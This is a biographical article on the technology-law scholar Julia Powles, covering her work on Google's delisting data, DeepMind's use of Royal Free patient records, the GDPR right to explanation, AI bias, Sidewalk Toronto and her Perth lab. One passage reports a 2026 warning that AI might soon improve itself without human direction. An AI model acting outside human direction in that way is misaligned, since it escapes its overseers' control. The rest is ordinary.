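# Julia Powles: a career in technology law from Perth to UCLA

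## Training, The Guardian and the DeepMind investigation, to 2017

Julia Powles is an Australian scholar of technology law. She studies how large technology companies gain power over data, public services and artificial intelligence, and how law might restrain them. Since 2025 she has run the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a joint institute of its law and engineering schools.

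Powles began in science, with an honours degree from the Australian National University (2004), followed by degrees in law and science from the University of Western Australia (2006), according to her UCLA School of Law faculty page. Her earliest listed publication is a 2006 paper on how a leaf's pores respond when the leaf is cut from the plant. After law school she clerked for Justice Garry Downes, a Federal Court of Australia judge and president of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal government decisions. According to the University of Cambridge, her work there covered administrative law, intellectual property and national security. She practised intellectual property law in Sydney at MinterEllison, a commercial firm. She went to Oxford on a Commonwealth Scholarship and in 2009 completed the Bachelor of Civil Law, a master's-level degree. She also wrote speeches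 in Geneva for the head of the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents, trademarks and copyright. Neither UCLA nor Cambridge gives dates for the clerkship, the law firm job or the speechwriting.

Powles's Cambridge doctorate (2015) was about the inventive concept in patent law, which is the inventor's core idea. A patent is valid only if the invention was not obvious, and a court has to identify the inventive concept before it can judge that. For several years she also wrote an annual digest of British patent decisions for a specialist journal.

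Cambridge then employed her in both its law faculty and its Computer Laboratory. Her main project was the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which was trying to set standards for how companies share data with researchers who study online crime. A second project, Managing EveryThing, dealt with control over data from networked everyday objects, mostly in museums and other cultural institutions. She published with computer scientists as well as lawyers. One 2015 paper, with Thomas Pasquier, is about making cloud software enforce rules on where data may be stored.

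### The right to be forgotten

By then she was already writing about Google. In May 2014 the European Union's top court ruled on a complaint from Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard. Searching his name on Google brought up old newspaper notices about an auction of his property to recover debts. The judges held that people in Europe can ask a search engine to remove such results when the information is inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant or excessive and no public interest outweighs the person's claim. The press called this the right to be forgotten, but "delisting" is more exact, because the search engine only removes the link from results for that person's name. The page stays online, and other searches still lead to it. The search company makes the first decision on every request, and Powles came to focus on this.

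She covered the ruling for The Guardian, where she was a contributing editor and policy fellow, according to *Dr. Julia Powles*, a conference biography from re:publica. In August 2014 she argued there that people should have a say in how the public remembers them, except in matters of public interest. A month later she questioned whether Google's advisory council, which was then touring European capitals, was the right body to lead the debate.

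A year after the ruling, Google had received more than 250,000 requests covering about a million links. It had removed just over 40% of the links it had reviewed, and had described its reasoning in about 40 cases. Powles and Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, organised an open letter asking Google to disclose more about its decisions, and 80 academics signed it. According to Goodman's account for the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, they came from 57 universities on five continents. The signatories disagreed about whether the ruling was good, but agreed that nobody outside Google had enough information to judge.

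The signatories wanted aggregate figures, not names or case files. The full text, which the Information Law and Policy Centre in London published, lists thirteen kinds, including the share of requests that concern health or old accusations, which public figures Google turns down, and how often the original publisher has any part in the decision. Only about 1% of the people whom Google refused went on to appeal, and data protection authorities took this as a sign that Google was striking the right balance. The signatories replied that the figure did not show this. As Goodman's post explains, only refusals can go to appeal. If Google removes too much, the person who asked is happy, and the publisher often doesn't know, since Google was notifying website owners in little more than a quarter of cases.

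Two months later The Guardian printed some of the missing figures, which Google had published by mistake. Sylvia Tippmann, a data journalist with a background in computational genetics, had found them. She was working on a better way to handle delisting requests, which she hoped to pitch to Google, and wanted to chart how approval rates differed between countries. As she explained in Online Journalism Blog's *How one journalist found hidden code in a Google report*, she looked for the data file behind Google's transparency report and found that there wasn't one; the numbers were in the web page's source code. The code also contained a good deal of data that the page never displayed, including requests grouped under labels such as "political", "public figure", "serious crime" and "private personal info", with the outcome of each group. She had friends save copies of the page before anyone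 could change it.

The Guardian was initially unenthusiastic about Tippmann's discovery, but Correctiv, a German investigative newsroom, took the story. Tippmann then interviewed Powles, who made the case for it to The Guardian. The paper agreed on condition that someone there independently checked the analysis. Powles co-wrote the story.

The story ran on 14 July 2015. Fewer than 5% of the nearly 220,000 delisting requests in the leaked Google data concerned criminals, politicians or public figures. The data ran up to March of that year, according to *Leaked Google Data* (2015), a summary by EPIC, an American privacy group that took the figures as a rebuke to Google and to media companies that had sensationalised the ruling. Google had received more than 280,000 requests by July, so the leak covered over three-quarters of them. Google approved nearly half of the requests about private and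 personal information and under a quarter of those about political and public figures, according to CIO's *Most Google de-listing requests are from everyday folk, leaked data shows*.

Google did not dispute that the data was real. It objected that the labels belonged to a test, dropped "because the data was not reliable enough for publication", as Davidson (2015) reported in Fortune in *This is the group that most wants to be forgotten by Google*. This was a fair warning, and Tippmann herself said that a couple of things in the data did not add up. But only Google could say how unreliable the labels were, and in May Powles and the other signatories had asked it for the figures that would have settled this.

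The headline number has another problem, unrelated to its reliability. "Public figure" describes a person, while "private personal info" describes what is on the page, so reading the second as "ordinary member of the public" requires a small assumption.

*Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (2019), by Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, all at Google, can be used to check the leaked data. It analysed 3.2 million links that about 500,000 people had asked the company to delist, and cited the academics' letter as an example of the demand for better data. From January 2016, Google's reviewers had labelled the people making requests separately from the content, which removes the ambiguity in the leak.

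| Who asked (January 2016 to May 2019) | Share of links | Google delisted |
|---|---|---|
| Private individuals | 84.3% | 46.5% |
| Minors | 5.6% | 77.2% |
| Public figures outside government | 4.0% | 37.7% |
| Officials and politicians | 3.5% | 13.2% |
| Companies | 2.2% | 0% |
| On behalf of the dead | 0.4% | 24.3% |

The two sets of figures do not match exactly, because the leak counted requests and Google's study counted links, and one request can list hundreds. A thousand heavy users, many of them law firms and reputation managers, accounted for 16% of the links. Still, the main finding of 2015 holds up well, since politicians and public figures together made up 7.5%. The leak seems to understate the role of crime. Bertram and colleagues found that 17% of removals related to the requester's legal history, including crimes and other wrongdoing. Many private individuals would like search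 engines to drop links about their convictions, and the ruling left open the hard question of whether search engines should do so.

### DeepMind and the Royal Free

Powles's next subject was also a deal over personal data that the public learned about late. In February 2016 DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014, announced that it was building a phone app called Streams with the Royal Free, a group of National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in north London. Streams would alert doctors to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function linked to some 40,000 deaths a year in Britain. DeepMind did not say how much data it held. In April 2016 the journalist Hal Hodson revealed in New Scientist that the hospitals had given DeepMind identifiable records of patients across the whole group. The records turned out to cover about 1.6 million people.

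Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, reconstructed the first year of the deal from contracts, public statements and documents released under freedom of information law. They began with the eight-page agreement that Google and the trust had signed in September 2015. Google and the trust said publicly that the data was for kidney injury, but the agreement also allowed Google to build tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems", and a platform called Patient Rescue that would offer analytics to NHS hospitals as a service. The agreement did not rule out artificial intelligence, and no clause backed up DeepMind's public promise to keep the records apart from Google's accounts and products. Powles and Hodson said they had no reason to doubt that the promise was sincere, but they objected that patients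 had to rely on a press statement.

Nobody had asked the patients for consent or told them how their data would be used. British rules allow this when the data is used for "direct care", meaning the prevention, investigation or treatment of illness in an identified individual. A patient who goes to a surgeon, for example, implicitly agrees that the ward nurse will see the notes. DeepMind and the Royal Free relied on this implied consent for everyone in the dataset.

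Powles and Hodson accepted the argument for patients who had the relevant blood test and whom doctors then monitored for kidney injury, but rejected it for everyone else. The data covered every admission, discharge and transfer going back more than five years, including those of people who had never had a blood test, had left the hospitals for good or had died. The Royal Free estimated that kidney injury affects somewhat more than one inpatient in six, which leaves as many as five in six outside the app's purpose, though Powles and Hodson called the fraction very unclear. They argued that if the chance of future illness makes something direct care, DeepMind could hold the records of every NHS patient in the country on the same grounds. They thought the app could have worked with less data by fetching a patient's history only once that patient had the blood test, or that the trust could have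 applied through an existing procedure for official approval to use confidential records without consent.

Their other legal point was about who is responsible for the data. In data protection law, a controller decides why and how personal data is used, and a processor handles it on the controller's instructions. Most of the duties, and the liability for damages, fall on the controller. The 2015 agreement named the Royal Free as controller and DeepMind as processor. Powles and Hodson argued that these roles depend on what the parties do, whatever the contract calls them. DeepMind was structuring, formatting and testing the data with expertise that the hospitals lacked, under a contract that left it wide discretion. Powles and Hodson cited an example from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. A firm that tracks hire cars for a rental company is more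 than a processor if it uses its own secret know-how to choose what data to collect and how to analyse it, even though the rental company set the overall aim. They concluded only that it was "clearly arguable" that DeepMind was a joint controller.

The last part of the paper moves from law to market power and is more speculative. The authors argued that NHS records have commercial value, and that rivals might find it very hard to catch up with the first company to train its systems on them. They proposed that the public should get something in return, such as a stake in the products or a guaranteed discount, and that several developers should compete for access to a much smaller dataset.

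### The complaint and the ruling

DeepMind complained to the journal, Health and Technology, on 15 May 2017. Its clinical lead, Dominic King, and five colleagues and advisers listed 37 alleged errors and unsupported statements, followed by ten points on alleged breaches of the journal's guidelines. They said only 28 of the 102 references came from academic publications.

Some of the 37 points are quibbles, but the best one addresses the central issue in the direct care argument. King and colleagues wrote that a care relationship exists between a clinician and a patient, never between a patient and a software supplier, so it makes no sense to ask whether DeepMind was "treating" 1.6 million people. Hospitals keep old records because they cannot know which patients will return, and family doctors' surgeries do the same using software hosted by outside companies. By this reasoning, Streams should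 not be treated differently.

This is a persuasive defence of a working records system, and the five-in-six argument doesn't really answer it. But Streams was not a working records system when the data arrived in late 2015. It went live in early 2017, so DeepMind held the records for more than a year while it built and tested a product. The comparison with the surgery's software doesn't cover that period.

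The ICO ruled on that period on 3 July 2017, seven weeks after the complaint. It found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act when it supplied the records of around 1.6 million patients for testing (ICO, *Royal Free*, 2017). Elizabeth Denham, the commissioner, said patients "would not have reasonably expected" this. She imposed no fine but asked the trust to sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the project, complete a privacy assessment and commission an outside audit.

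DeepMind responded the same day. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) conceded that the company had underestimated the rules on patient data and had thought too little about patients and the public: "We got that wrong, and we need to do better." Mustafa Suleyman was a co-founder of DeepMind, and King had signed the complaint in May. They also pointed out that the ICO had treated DeepMind as a processor throughout, which mattered because the regulator's power to fine, up to £500,000, applied to controllers.

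Powles and Hodson were right about the missing legal basis, but the ICO did not accept their argument on joint control. It is hard to say how much the paper contributed to the ruling, because the ICO had opened its investigation in 2016, after the New Scientist story and well before the paper came out.

The journal took until April 2018 to publish the dispute. In *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018), editor-in-chief Luis Kun wrote that he and his board had decided to print DeepMind's complaint in full, give the authors equal room to answer, and let the paper stand. He said that the guidelines were only guidelines, that the paper had passed peer review, and that academic articles are not the only credible sources. Most of the evidence on the subject lay in contracts and press statements, so it is difficult to see what else the authors could have cited.

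In their reply, Powles and Hodson (2018) complained that DeepMind was rebutting charges they had never made, such as illegal data mining. They had said that outsiders could not check whether the records were being misused, not that anyone was misusing them, and they added that DeepMind and the Royal Free had both rebuffed their requests for audit results. On the controller question, they argued that the ICO had accepted DeepMind's description of itself without testing it, and they quoted the National Data Guardian, the official adviser on health data, who thought the contract looked in part like one between two controllers. Powles had by then moved to New York, where she gave a talk on AI and power that the Carnegie Council's *Julia Powles* page dates to May 2018.

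### What became of Streams and the patients' claim

The audit requested by the ICO, carried out by the law firm Linklaters, came out in 2018 and favoured the hospitals. According to Royal Free London's summary, the trust's use of Streams at the time was lawful, DeepMind used the data only to provide the app, and the app contained no artificial intelligence, just a simple decision tree that the whole NHS uses. Linklaters also thought that the earlier testing could count as direct care, but the National Data Guardian did not accept that. In July 2019 the ICO said it had no further concerns about how Streams handled data.

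DeepMind announced in November 2018 that the Streams app and its team would move to Google itself, and the Royal Free signed new agreements with Google Health in 2019. The move shows why Powles and Hodson wanted the boundary between the two companies in a contract, although it does not show that anyone linked patient records to Google accounts. Streams has not led to the Google monopoly over health analytics that they feared. Google dropped the app in 2021 to concentrate on another clinical tool, Care Studio, as MobiHealthNews' *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* reported, and the Royal Free had stopped using it altogether by the end of January 2023.

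The patients' case outlasted the app. Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 for misuse of private information, on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. English law lets one person sue for many only if they all have "the same interest", so Prismall could not rely on anyone's particular illness or distress. He claimed only for the loss of control over their data, which every patient shared. The court therefore had to test the weakest claim in the group. Mrs Justice Heather Williams imagined a patient who had visited once, for nothing sensitive, whose record barely mentioned the condition, who felt no upset, and who had already posted the same details online. Because that patient's claim would fail, she struck out the whole case in May 2023.

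In December 2024 the Court of Appeal upheld Williams's decision in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, but its judgment did not vindicate the deal. The judges recorded that Google and DeepMind had a contractual right to use the records for more than direct care, that no patient knew of the transfer, and that the trust had not used the official procedure for sharing confidential records without consent. Williams had found that "some, but by no means all" of the disputed uses were direct care, which is close to what Powles and Hodson had argued in 2017. Google had also pointed to two patients, including Prismall, who had talked to newspapers about their treatment, an argument the judges called unattractive. They left open whether individual patients could still sue, subject to time limits, but warned that a group claim of this kind is "always going to be very difficult to bring".

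## New York and the critique of technical fixes for AI, 2017 to 2019

Powles's publications and talks show where she worked in New York, but not when each post began or ended. In late 2017 she listed affiliations with Cornell Tech, Cornell University's technology campus in the city, New York University (NYU), and St John's College, Cambridge. In May 2018 she told an audience that she held a joint appointment at Cornell Tech and NYU's law school. By December she was a research fellow at NYU's Information Law Institute and a 2018 Poynter Fellow at Yale, according to cApStAn's *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues*, a summary of an essay she published that month. In 2019 she signed her work as an associate professor at the University of Western Australia.

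Researchers were then looking for ways to make AI systems fairer or easier to explain. Powles worked with some of them, but by the end of 2018 she was arguing that much of this effort distracted people from the questions of who controlled the systems and whether anyone should build them.

### The right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, took effect in May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to face decisions that a machine makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In those two cases the company must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the result. Recital 71, part of the law's non-binding preamble, also mentions an explanation, which Article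 22 does not.

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two Oxford researchers, wrote that the GDPR created a "right to explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, disagreed. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a particular decision. Articles 13 and 14 require companies, when they collect data, to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues reasoned that this information could only concern the system in general, because no decision exists yet. They read Article 15, which lets people ask for information later, the same way because it uses the same words. They noted that negotiators had rejected a proposal to put the recital's phrase about explanation into Article 22. In their view, people had only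 a limited "right to be informed".

In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), Powles and Andrew Selbst, a researcher at the New York institute Data & Society, argued that both sides had neglected the word "meaningful". They said the information has to mean something to the person affected, who probably has no technical training, and should be judged by whether that person can use it. Someone turned down by an automated system, for instance, should learn enough to judge whether they have a discrimination claim. Selbst and Powles didn't want the law to prescribe a format, because a rule requiring a list of the main factors might rule out neural networks that a company could explain in some other way. But they accepted that if a technology could not meet the requirement at all, companies would have to change it before they could lawfully use it for these decisions.

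They also attacked the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model is usually deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, so anyone who fully understands the model and has an applicant's data can work out why the applicant got that result. This argument is correct but doesn't settle much, because the GDPR doesn't require a full account of the model, and a partial one can leave people unable to understand their results. For example, a list of the factors that matter most on average explains a good deal about a typical applicant's result but almost nothing about an unusual applicant's. Selbst and Powles saw this problem and replied that the right belongs to each individual, so a company that gives the unusual applicant useless information has not complied. Determinism is also a weaker premise now than in 2017, since chatbots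 normally choose their words partly at random.

In their combative article, Selbst and Powles accused Wachter and colleagues of defining the right to explanation narrowly so they could reject it, and predicted that the first company to defend a case under these provisions would quote the title of Wachter and colleagues' paper. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, doubted that explanation was the right remedy. They put more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as the right to have data erased and the duty to assess risks in advance.

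A court case about a €10-a-month phone contract tested the question. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract to a customer, identified in court papers as CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The credit company told CK very little about the assessment and said that a trade secret protected the rest. Richard de la Tour (2024), the advocate general who advised the judges before they ruled, pointed out in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the information she did receive suggested her credit was excellent.

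The Court of Justice of the European Union decided the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), C-203/22, in February 2025. It held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system works and of the result it gave them. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. For a credit score, it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed explanations of this kind in a later paper with Chris Russell. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment*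 (2025), a country may not make a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

On the main question, the judges gave the same answer as Selbst and Powles had in 2017. They found the right in one of the articles that the two had pointed to, and they also linked it to a person's ability to contest the decision. There is some evidence that the 2017 paper had an influence. Richard de la Tour cited it for the view that "meaningful information" must be understood functionally, and again when he advised against making companies disclose material that only experts can follow. But he listed it as one of nine publications on the subject, including the one by Wachter and colleagues, and he cited other authors for the "genuine right" passage that the judges adopted.

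The law firm CMS wrote that the ruling had laid the debate to rest, but it is less clear how much the ruling will help people challenge decisions. *Dun & Bradstreet*, a commentary on the case, describes the ruling as a "pyrrhic victory" because people cannot insist on in-depth technical information and a claim of trade secrecy sets off a burdensome procedure.

### The Carnegie Council talk

A week before the GDPR took effect, Powles spoke at the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics organisation, at the end of a day of talks on AI. She complained that nobody had mentioned the companies building it. She then described five "seductive diversions" that she thought kept people from discussing power.

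Powles began with philosophical puzzles such as the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. She thought academics liked these toy worlds because power in the real one was too hard to deal with, though she made an exception for philosophy that helps people write rules. She described abstract vocabulary as a rhetorical diversion. New York had just announced a task force on accountability for automated systems, and experts told her it would help the public understand algorithms. When she asked them what an algorithm was, they said it was a sort of recipe. She replied that people who lose out to these systems don't need anyone to educate them about it.

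The procedural diversion was the habit of handing AI policy to "multi-stakeholder" bodies, which bring together companies, academics and campaigners. Powles's example was the Partnership on AI, an industry-led group. Supporters of such bodies say that governments don't build the technology and that lobbyists influence them too easily. Powles answered that governments don't build cars or drugs either but still regulate them, and that multi-stakeholder bodies include the lobbyists directly. She had worked at a United Nations agency and followed internet governance for years, and she expected AI bodies to have the same result, with everyone taking part but nothing of substance happening.

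She used "inversionary" to describe diversions in which people mistake part of a problem for the whole. Her examples included research on AI bias and on explaining algorithms, which was the subject of her own article with Selbst a few months earlier. Another was the question "But what about China?", which she said people use to avoid talking about what their own institutions could do.

The existential diversion was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Powles considered it a comfortable subject because nobody who takes a side has to be proved right in their own lifetime, and said that people with the luxury to worry about it had already talked about it enough. She had a low opinion of the technology. She liked to ask computer scientists whether machine learning was "just sexed-up statistics with a slant", and said that AI systems were "running a loop on the past and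 calling it the future". She admired translation software and programs that find tiny lesions in medical images, but did not think a program's victory at the board game Go gave lawyers reason to fear for their profession.

Both judgements look weaker now. AI systems still learn statistical patterns from data, but in October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* refuted two standard assumptions in computer science with a proof first produced by an Anthropic model. A month later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), so superintelligence can no longer safely be treated as a distant topic. Powles was speaking in 2018 and may have changed her mind since.

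Instead of the diversions, Powles wanted people to discuss digital dependency, monopolies, the weakness of regulators, energy and the public uses of AI. She argued that once cities and medical implants rely on networked software, keeping them running crowds out concerns such as privacy. To address monopolies, she suggested that the law could limit how long companies control the data they had hoarded, or charge them a levy for it. Her thinking here seems to owe something to patent law, the subject of her doctorate, which grants exclusive rights for a limited period.

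Powles worried that the GDPR's fines, up to 4% of a company's global revenue, might backfire. Companies that used to pay small fines without complaint would fight large ones, and regulators would become more cautious. Regulators did go on to impose large fines, including one of €1.2 billion in 2023 on Facebook's owner, Meta, which appealed.

Powles was early to draw attention to AI's energy use, though her figure was too high. She said cloud computing used 3% of the world's energy, but Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that all data centres used about 1% of the world's electricity.

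Her last subject, which followed from the DeepMind investigation, was whether public institutions could develop AI themselves. She thought they could, because public bodies often hold the large sets of records, built up over many years, that AI needs, and governments could pay for the large amount of computing power. People often defended Google and Facebook by asking whether having nothing would be better, which she thought was the wrong comparison.

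Powles also criticised her own field for what she called the "chapter 10 problem", in which writers spend nine chapters on what is wrong and then hastily add a few solutions in the last. The talk has the same weakness. Its most concrete proposal is a regulator that would approve AI systems before companies use them widely, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. She said nearly everyone in the field suggested something like this, but hardly anyone had worked out what it would look like.

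### "Solving" bias

AI bias means systematically worse or unfair results for some groups of people. Powles developed her point about bias with Helen Nissenbaum, who directed the Digital Life Initiative at Cornell Tech, in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published on Medium in December 2018. They complained that academics and businesses had turned fairness into a mathematical target, and that this had narrowed the thinking of ethicists, lawyers and journalists too.

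One of their examples was facial recognition. *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in early 2018, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The obvious fix is to train the software on more photographs of darker-skinned women.

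Powles and Nissenbaum had three objections to technical fixes for AI bias. Bias is a social problem, so a purely computational fix does not address its causes. A successful fix can also do harm, because a system that recognises women of colour more reliably makes it easier to watch a group that already faces discrimination. Finally, the focus on fixes draws attention away from more basic questions, such as whether anyone should build these systems and who decides. They wanted people outside the companies to have the power to hold the companies to account, and to stop a system if it did too much harm to society.

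The harm a more accurate system does depends on how it is used. Fixing a phone that fails to recognise its owner harms nobody. Even in policing, inaccurate software doesn't protect people from surveillance. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for theft after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to an image of the thief.

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), the fairness researchers Rediet Abebe, Solon Barocas and colleagues accepted that technical work can leave deeper injustices untouched, but argued that it can still help people who want larger changes. Researchers can use computing to measure a problem, or to show that a technical fix cannot deliver what its sellers promise. An institution that automates a decision has to state its goals explicitly, so other people can dispute them. A biased algorithm can also draw public attention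 back to an old injustice.

Facial recognition offers some support to both sides. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found in 2019 that companies had responded to *Gender Shades* by making their programs more accurate, which is the outcome Powles and Nissenbaum warned about. But in this case, research on bias didn't stop people from asking whether the systems should exist. Campaigners also used evidence of bias to argue against the technology itself, and in May 2019 San Francisco banned its own agencies from using it.

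### Sidewalk Toronto

Powles then returned to examining a single deal, this time with Ellen Goodman, who had organised the 2015 open letter to Google with her. *Urbanism Under Google* (Goodman and Powles, 2019) examined a plan for a high-tech neighbourhood on Toronto's waterfront by Sidewalk Labs, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Sidewalk Labs' partner was Waterfront Toronto, a development corporation set up by the federal, provincial and city governments in 2001. The site, Quayside, covered 12 acres, but the partners were also interested in the 880 acres of the eastern waterfront.

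As at the Royal Free, the public learned the terms late. Waterfront Toronto first contacted Sidewalk in June 2016, months before it invited bids in March 2017, and then gave bidders only six weeks. Its board had a few days to consider the first agreement, with the prime minister already due to announce the deal. The partners published a four-page summary and kept the full 29 pages secret until 31 July 2018, the day a new agreement replaced them. Freedom of information law didn't cover Waterfront Toronto, so nobody could use it to get the document sooner. Sidewalk was offering some $50 million, while governments were spending C$1.25 billion on flood protection that would make the neighbouring land fit to build on. One Waterfront Toronto board member, the property developer Julie Di Lorenzo, resigned in protest, as did some of its data advisers.

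Goodman and Powles also worried about Sidewalk's software. The company planned a "digital layer" of data about the neighbourhood, which other programs would get through an application programming interface (API). Whoever owns an API can change its terms or cut users off, and the city would have been one of the users. For example, Sidewalk proposed to manage kerb space this way, so officials would have had to use the company's platform to enforce Toronto's parking laws.

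They cited Google Fiber, a broadband service, as a warning. Louisville, Kentucky, let Google lay cable in very shallow trenches and went to court against existing broadband companies on its behalf. Google pulled out in 2019, leaving cracked streets and exposed cable, and agreed to pay the city $3.84 million for repairs.

The study's evidence on secrecy is much firmer than its evidence on software. It ends with the release of Sidewalk's full plan in 2019, so its criticism of the digital layer rests on early proposals for something that nobody built. Louisville is also an odd precedent for domination, since the problem there was that Google left. Goodman and Powles recommended an independent review of each service, normal purchasing rules and city control of any body set up to manage the data. They opposed giving any one company the role of "co-master developer". In *We the North*, a review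 of the article, Mac Síthigh (2019) left open whether the project could still address these criticisms.

Sidewalk withdrew on 7 May 2020, citing economic uncertainty, according to York University's *Sidewalk Labs Withdraws from Quayside Development Project* (2020). Its chief executive, Daniel Doctoroff, said it had become too difficult to make the 12 acres "financially viable" without sacrificing core parts of the plan, Dezeen reported in *Sidewalk Labs abandons Toronto smart city during pandemic*. Bianca Wylie, a leading local critic, thought this explanation ignored years of public involvement, according to *In Toronto, Google’s Attempt to Privatize Government Fails*, Platform.coop's summary of her article on the withdrawal.

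The Toronto project failed, and Botero Arcila (2025), in *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable*, calls it the most notable failure of a smart-city project to date. There is no clear evidence that Goodman and Powles's article affected Sidewalk's decision, although some biographies of Powles count the case as a success for her. Goodman and Powles themselves credited the resistance to a small band of citizens, journalists and civic groups. The opposition as a whole may have had an effect through the project's finances. In October 2019 Waterfront Toronto had held Sidewalk to the original 12 acres, so the company had to make the scheme pay without the much larger area it wanted.

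## Directing the technology and policy lab in Perth, 2019 to 2025

Powles moved back to Perth in 2019, after 12 years in Europe and the United States, to join the law school at the University of Western Australia (UWA), where she had studied. That year she was also the first chief executive of Frontier Technology, a new programme at the Minderoo Foundation, with a portfolio of projects worth A$25 million, according to her profile at the Australian Institute of Company Directors.

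Minderoo is a large Australian philanthropy that Andrew and Nicola Forrest founded in 2001, as Minderoo Foundation's *Our leadership* records. Andrew Forrest made his fortune in iron ore with Fortescue Metals Group, whose dividends help pay for the foundation's work. The plans for Frontier Technology in Minderoo Foundation's *Annual Report 2019* had a lot in common with Powles's Carnegie Council talk. The foundation complained that most statements about "ethical AI" had no force, and that the biggest technology companies were paying for much of the research on how to govern them, which it called "industry capture". It also set some red lines, such as that nobody should build machines without an off switch and that company directors should not escape liability because software carried out their decisions.

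Minderoo thought it was well placed to do this work because it had "no vested interests in any specific technology policy or outcome". It didn't depend on money from Google or Facebook. But Fortescue runs driverless trucks at its mines, and in 2022 Andrew Forrest began a private prosecution of Facebook's owner, Meta, over scam advertisements that used his image. Federal prosecutors dropped the case in 2024. Powles is a critic of corporate power, but nobody seems to have questioned her in print about accepting a mining billionaire's money. Her lab later described the money as a gift and said its researchers worked free of outside influence.

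### The Tech Impact Network

Frontier Technology's main project was the Tech Impact Network, a group of research programmes at UWA, Cambridge, New York University, UCLA and Oxford. It had three themes. "Tackling lawlessness" meant getting more countries to adopt laws that control large technology companies. "Empowering workers" meant giving expert help to labour organisations, and "reimagining tech" meant using art and design to show what technology in the public interest might look like. Its academics included Meredith Whittaker in New York, Safiya Noble at UCLA and John Naughton at Cambridge. Minderoo Foundation's *2020 Annual Report* called the UWA lab the "lighthouse centre" for this research.

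The University of Oxford's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance launched* called Powles the network's "architect". According to her company directors' profile, she also founded and led it.

Sources disagree about how long the network was meant to last. A launch notice reprinted by a South African site, Social TV's *Minderoo Foundation launches $14 million global ‘Tech Impact Network’*, described a five-year programme with a total of A$20 million (US$14 million) in "initial grants". Oxford also said five years. The profile gives the same A$20 million but describes a three-year alliance, from 2020 to 2023. It leaves out Oxford, perhaps because Oxford's share was a fund for small experimental grants. Both timelines could be right if Minderoo planned for five years and paid for three.

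In August 2020 the UCLA Center for Critical Internet Inquiry, which Noble ran with Sarah Roberts, announced that it would receive US$2.9 million. This centre is separate from the UCLA institute that Powles now runs. UWA's lab received A$4.8 million, so the two grants together made up a little under half of the total.

By 2022 the foundation was putting more emphasis on campaigning. Minderoo Foundation's *Frontier Technology* (2022) lists shareholder activism, protection for whistleblowers and help for small Australian publishers bargaining with Google. But the foundation kept paying for some of the academic work. In July 2026 the Cambridge centre announced a new three-year gift of £3 million, according to the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Bringing responsible AI and business leadership together* (2026).

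### The lab

UWA announced the Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab on 14 August 2020, and it began work that October. Powles directed it with Jacqueline Alderson, a specialist in biomechanics and machine learning who had worked on technology for health and sport. They aimed to develop rules for countries that mostly import their technology, such as Australia and its neighbours around the Indian Ocean.

Powles said in the University of Western Australia's *New tech and policy lab to tackle biggest challenges* (2020) that no country had the laws, policies and institutions "to effectively govern the tech ecosystem". The lab called this "lawlessness", which is too strong if it means there were no rules. The GDPR had been in force for two years, and Powles had written about how to use it. Her complaint makes more sense as one about enforcement. At the Royal Free, for instance, the regulator found a breach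 of the law but fined nobody.

Researchers elsewhere led the first three projects. Kimberlee Weatherall at the University of Sydney studied remedies available in private lawsuits, Will Bateman at the Australian National University studied protections in public law, and the Australian Academy of Science looked at data in professional sport. The lab grew to about 20 researchers, staff and affiliates.

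At some point the lab dropped Minderoo from its name. UWA was still calling it the Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab in April 2022, but Stanford University's profile of Powles, who was a visiting scholar there from February to June 2024, calls it the UWA Tech & Policy Lab. The lab's *About us* page says that Minderoo made gifts in 2020 and 2021 and that the lab has "no ongoing affiliation" with the foundation, but gives no reason for the change. The simplest explanation is that the money ran out, which would fit the end date of 2023 in the Stanford profile, but neither side has said so. UWA made the lab one of its strategic research centres in November 2023.

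### Athlete data

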